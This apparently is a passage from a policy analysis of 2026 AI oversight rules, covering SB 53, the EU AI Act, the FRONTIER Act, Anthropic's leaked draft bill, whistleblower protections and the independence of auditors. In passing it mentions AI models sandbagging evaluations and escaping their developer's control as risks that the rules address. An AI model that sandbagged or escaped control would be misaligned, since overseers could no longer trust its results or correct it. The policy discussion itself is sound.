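### Rules in force and bills on paper

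| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines available since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced in Congress in May 2025, not passed |
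| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026, not passed |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Circulated privately, with revisions promised in October |

SB 53 comes closest to penalizing selective presentation. Developers of frontier models may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The ban is not limited to published documents, so it might cover a private briefing in Washington, though no court appears to have tested this. The ban does not forbid silence, but the largest developers must also publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to a state office within 15 days, and regularly send that office a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would hardly deter a lab that expected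 to earn $100 million from an early launch. New York's law is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports.

The EU has much stronger powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Companies can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to work hard at eliciting a model's abilities, to guard against sandbagging, and in most cases to use independent outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The Commission is not a national-security body and has no obligation to share what it learns with Washington.

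A president might be able to compel some reports without a new statute. The Biden administration based its short-lived reporting rule on the Defense Production Act of 1950, whose main powers Congress must periodically renew. But Trump's June order disclaims any mandatory licensing, and his administration has shown no sign of wanting to compel reports.

### The FRONTIER Act

The bill closest to filling the gap in federal law is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a report on the model before or at release. In that report, the company could not knowingly "convey a false impression" about any required subject. This wording is well suited to addressing selective presentation, since true statements alone can create a false impression.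 But it applies only to the published report, so a lab could still give officials a false impression in a private briefing.

The bill also covers several things that a pre-launch review misses. Large developers would send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Developers would also have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred. OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare breach on 10 September. Under the bill, it would have had to tell the Commerce Department by about 15 August if the breach had counted as a "loss of control", one of the listed incidents.

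The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the developer could get a quick hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal body could restrict a model on those grounds. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

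In exchange, states could not impose their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting. In the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Peters praised the bill's uniform standards as better than "a fifty-state patchwork". But SB 53 bans misleading statements, and the federal bill has no equivalent ban for briefings. If the new law displaced SB 53's ban, labs would have more freedom to mislead officials in private than they have now.

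The bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists its last recorded action as referral to two House committees on 23 July. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, wanted the bill to go through committee in September with new language on keeping models contained. According to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

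A more modest bill by Obernolte, which would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, passed the House Science Committee in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a federal testing role in October (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Any bill that does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

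### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The harm would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.

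Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that this might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The court would not defer to the department or to independent evaluators, and it would have to weigh how much a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale. The government would also have to prove its case with evidence held mostly by the lab, which is a further difficulty if the lab has been selective about what it shared.

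Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put some of the company's ideas into legislative language at policymakers' request and did not include everything the company wanted. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not persuaded, because a company that circulates a bill is showing Congress what it is asking for. Hashim does think the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, escaped models and AI that does AI research. Anthropic also has an understandable reason to want a court involved, because in June it lost two models to a decision made without an agreed test.

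### Staff who know what officials did not see

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law, so they do little for an employee who thinks a lab gave officials an accurate but too favourable briefing. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, put nearly $2 million in shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the law had offered him little protection, because the risks that worried him and others in the industry were not illegal.

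SB 53 already protects certain employees who tell a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Since misleading statements about catastrophic risk violate the act, a safety researcher in California who told CAISI that a briefing had been misleading would have a good claim to protection. But the law covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so the people who prepare briefing slides may not qualify.

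The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced, would protect workers across the industry who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. Employers could not use contracts to remove this protection. The official summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no such protection.

Neither bill targets selective presentation, where the danger may be modest or not yet possible to judge. A more suitable rule would protect any employee who, in good faith, corrects or completes what the lab has told a government body. Officials could help by routinely giving the lab's technical staff a written summary of the briefing and a confidential address for comments. Even with a good law, employees may doubt that they could prove a dismissal was retaliation, so some will still keep quiet.

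### Who should choose and pay the auditors?

An independent auditor can read files that a lab would not hand to the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. The auditor would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would have to describe any serious limits on what it could see. It would report at least every six months to the department and the lab at the same time, so the lab could not soften the report first. A senior auditor would certify that the report omitted nothing material.

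Each lab would still choose its own auditor. The advocacy group Fathom welcomes the prospect of a competitive market in verification, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. He raised this concern about Anthropic's draft, which lets evaluators certify themselves and lets labs pay them, provided the fee does not depend on the result. Licensing would set a minimum standard, but a lab could still pick the most lenient licensed firm, which would give firms that hoped to keep a contract a reason to be lenient.

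In Gujarat, auditors reported far more honestly when the regulator assigned them, a central fund paid them and others rechecked their work. The FRONTIER Act includes something like the rechecks, because the department could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an earlier finding. The department could also revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. Congress could add assignment and central payment fairly easily, because the bill already charges large developers a fee to run a public register, and a larger fee could pay for auditors whom the department assigned.

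A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, test models against the classified benchmark. At present the NSA helps to set that benchmark and also decides which models meet it. The centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on the labs for money. The memo estimates the cost at $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. Five labs sharing $50 million would pay $10 million each, about 0.3 per cent of the AI spending that brings a company under the bill's auditing rule. But the centres depend on the Defense Department, which is also a customer for powerful models and so has an interest in their success.

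An auditor's access affects what they can find as much as their pay does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), argues that public reports can't settle whether a lab's safety claims are true, because much of the evidence is legitimately confidential. It calls for auditors to have deep and secure access to that evidence, and defines four levels of assurance, from an audit of a particular system over a limited period to continuous checking designed to hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

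Those levels are useful because a lab could otherwise advertise any audit as proof of safety. An auditor who sees only the release version and selected results can confirm that the results are real but cannot find the missing ones. Finding those requires the complete run logs, earlier checkpoints, private interviews and enough computing power to repeat the tests. The FRONTIER Act's wording is broad enough to cover most of this, but its record-keeping rules concern reports and the material behind them, so they would not require a lab to keep its old checkpoints.

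### Secret tests and secret rules

Governments have good reasons to keep the content of a test secret. A lab that knows the tasks can prepare for them, and a task may describe a working attack or reveal which weaknesses worry the NSA. American bank supervisors kept their models from the banks for similar reasons until 2025, and critics of their decision to publish expect more gaming by banks. But the Federation of American Scientists' memo warns that labs may stay out of a voluntary scheme if they can't see what officials are testing or whether officials treat every company alike. Officials could partly address this objection by publishing tasks after retiring them.

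Security is a reason to withhold only a few pages of a review's rules. The rules cover which kinds of model are reviewed, how long a review lasts, who conducts it, what officials may ask for and what happens if a model does badly. Spies could use a list of trusted partners to work out where to look for an unreleased model, and a detailed account of the secure environment would help them break in. A lab that knew the exact threshold would know how far it could go before officials took an interest. But it is hard to see how an enemy could exploit knowing which agency is in charge.

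The White House did almost the reverse of what the bank supervisors had done, showing the August framework to the large labs under review and withholding it from everyone else. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 25 organisations from left and right asked for the framework to be published, and that smaller and open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. Labs can still prepare for the review under this kind of secrecy, but outsiders can't judge whether it is any good. According to Nolan, Trahan has argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it.

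It also excludes outsiders like those who caught Volkswagen. The West Virginia team had no official role, but could spot the problem because the emissions limit and the laboratory procedure were public. A researcher who finds that a released model will help with an attack can't tell whether the reviewers missed this, accepted it or saw a different version. If the government published even a one-page statement for each model, with the version, the main tests and the conclusions, outsiders could check it against their own findings.

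### The case for staying informal

Informal oversight is fast. The White House restricted GPT-5.6 within days, while the FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write the licensing rules, then allows labs a year after the first licence to hire an auditor, who has up to six months to report. The first audit could therefore arrive two years after the bill became law. By comparison, OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra in about five months. A legal definition can also become outdated, whereas officials in an informal discussion can ask about a danger that no statute mentions.

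Secrecy is also useful in these discussions. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign group is trying to steal a lab's weights, or that a flaw found by a model affects a weapons system. It can tell a few cleared employees and get an answer the same day. Apparently no law required Anthropic and OpenAI to take their cryptography findings to the government first. A law could provide for classified reports, but people speak more freely when they are not creating a record that a prosecutor could use.

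Penalties could make labs share less. If a lab can be fined for a misleading omission, its lawyers will want to check every statement, and officials may get a cautious document instead of an engineer's early worry. The lab might also run fewer tests, since it can't be penalised for withholding results it doesn't have. American aviation has a partial solution. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential programme run by NASA can generally avoid a penalty for it. An AI law could similarly protect early, incomplete warnings and punish only labs that knowingly let officials go on believing something false. The good-faith exceptions in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act partly do this.

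American oversight already penalises labs in practice, which weakens the argument from candour. Labs have seen the government pull two models from the market and hold back a third because of what it learned about them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", Nolan reports. A lab that gives officials bad news may lose months of sales, but it risks very little by leaving that news out of the briefing. A penalty for misleading omissions would at least make it riskier to keep quiet.
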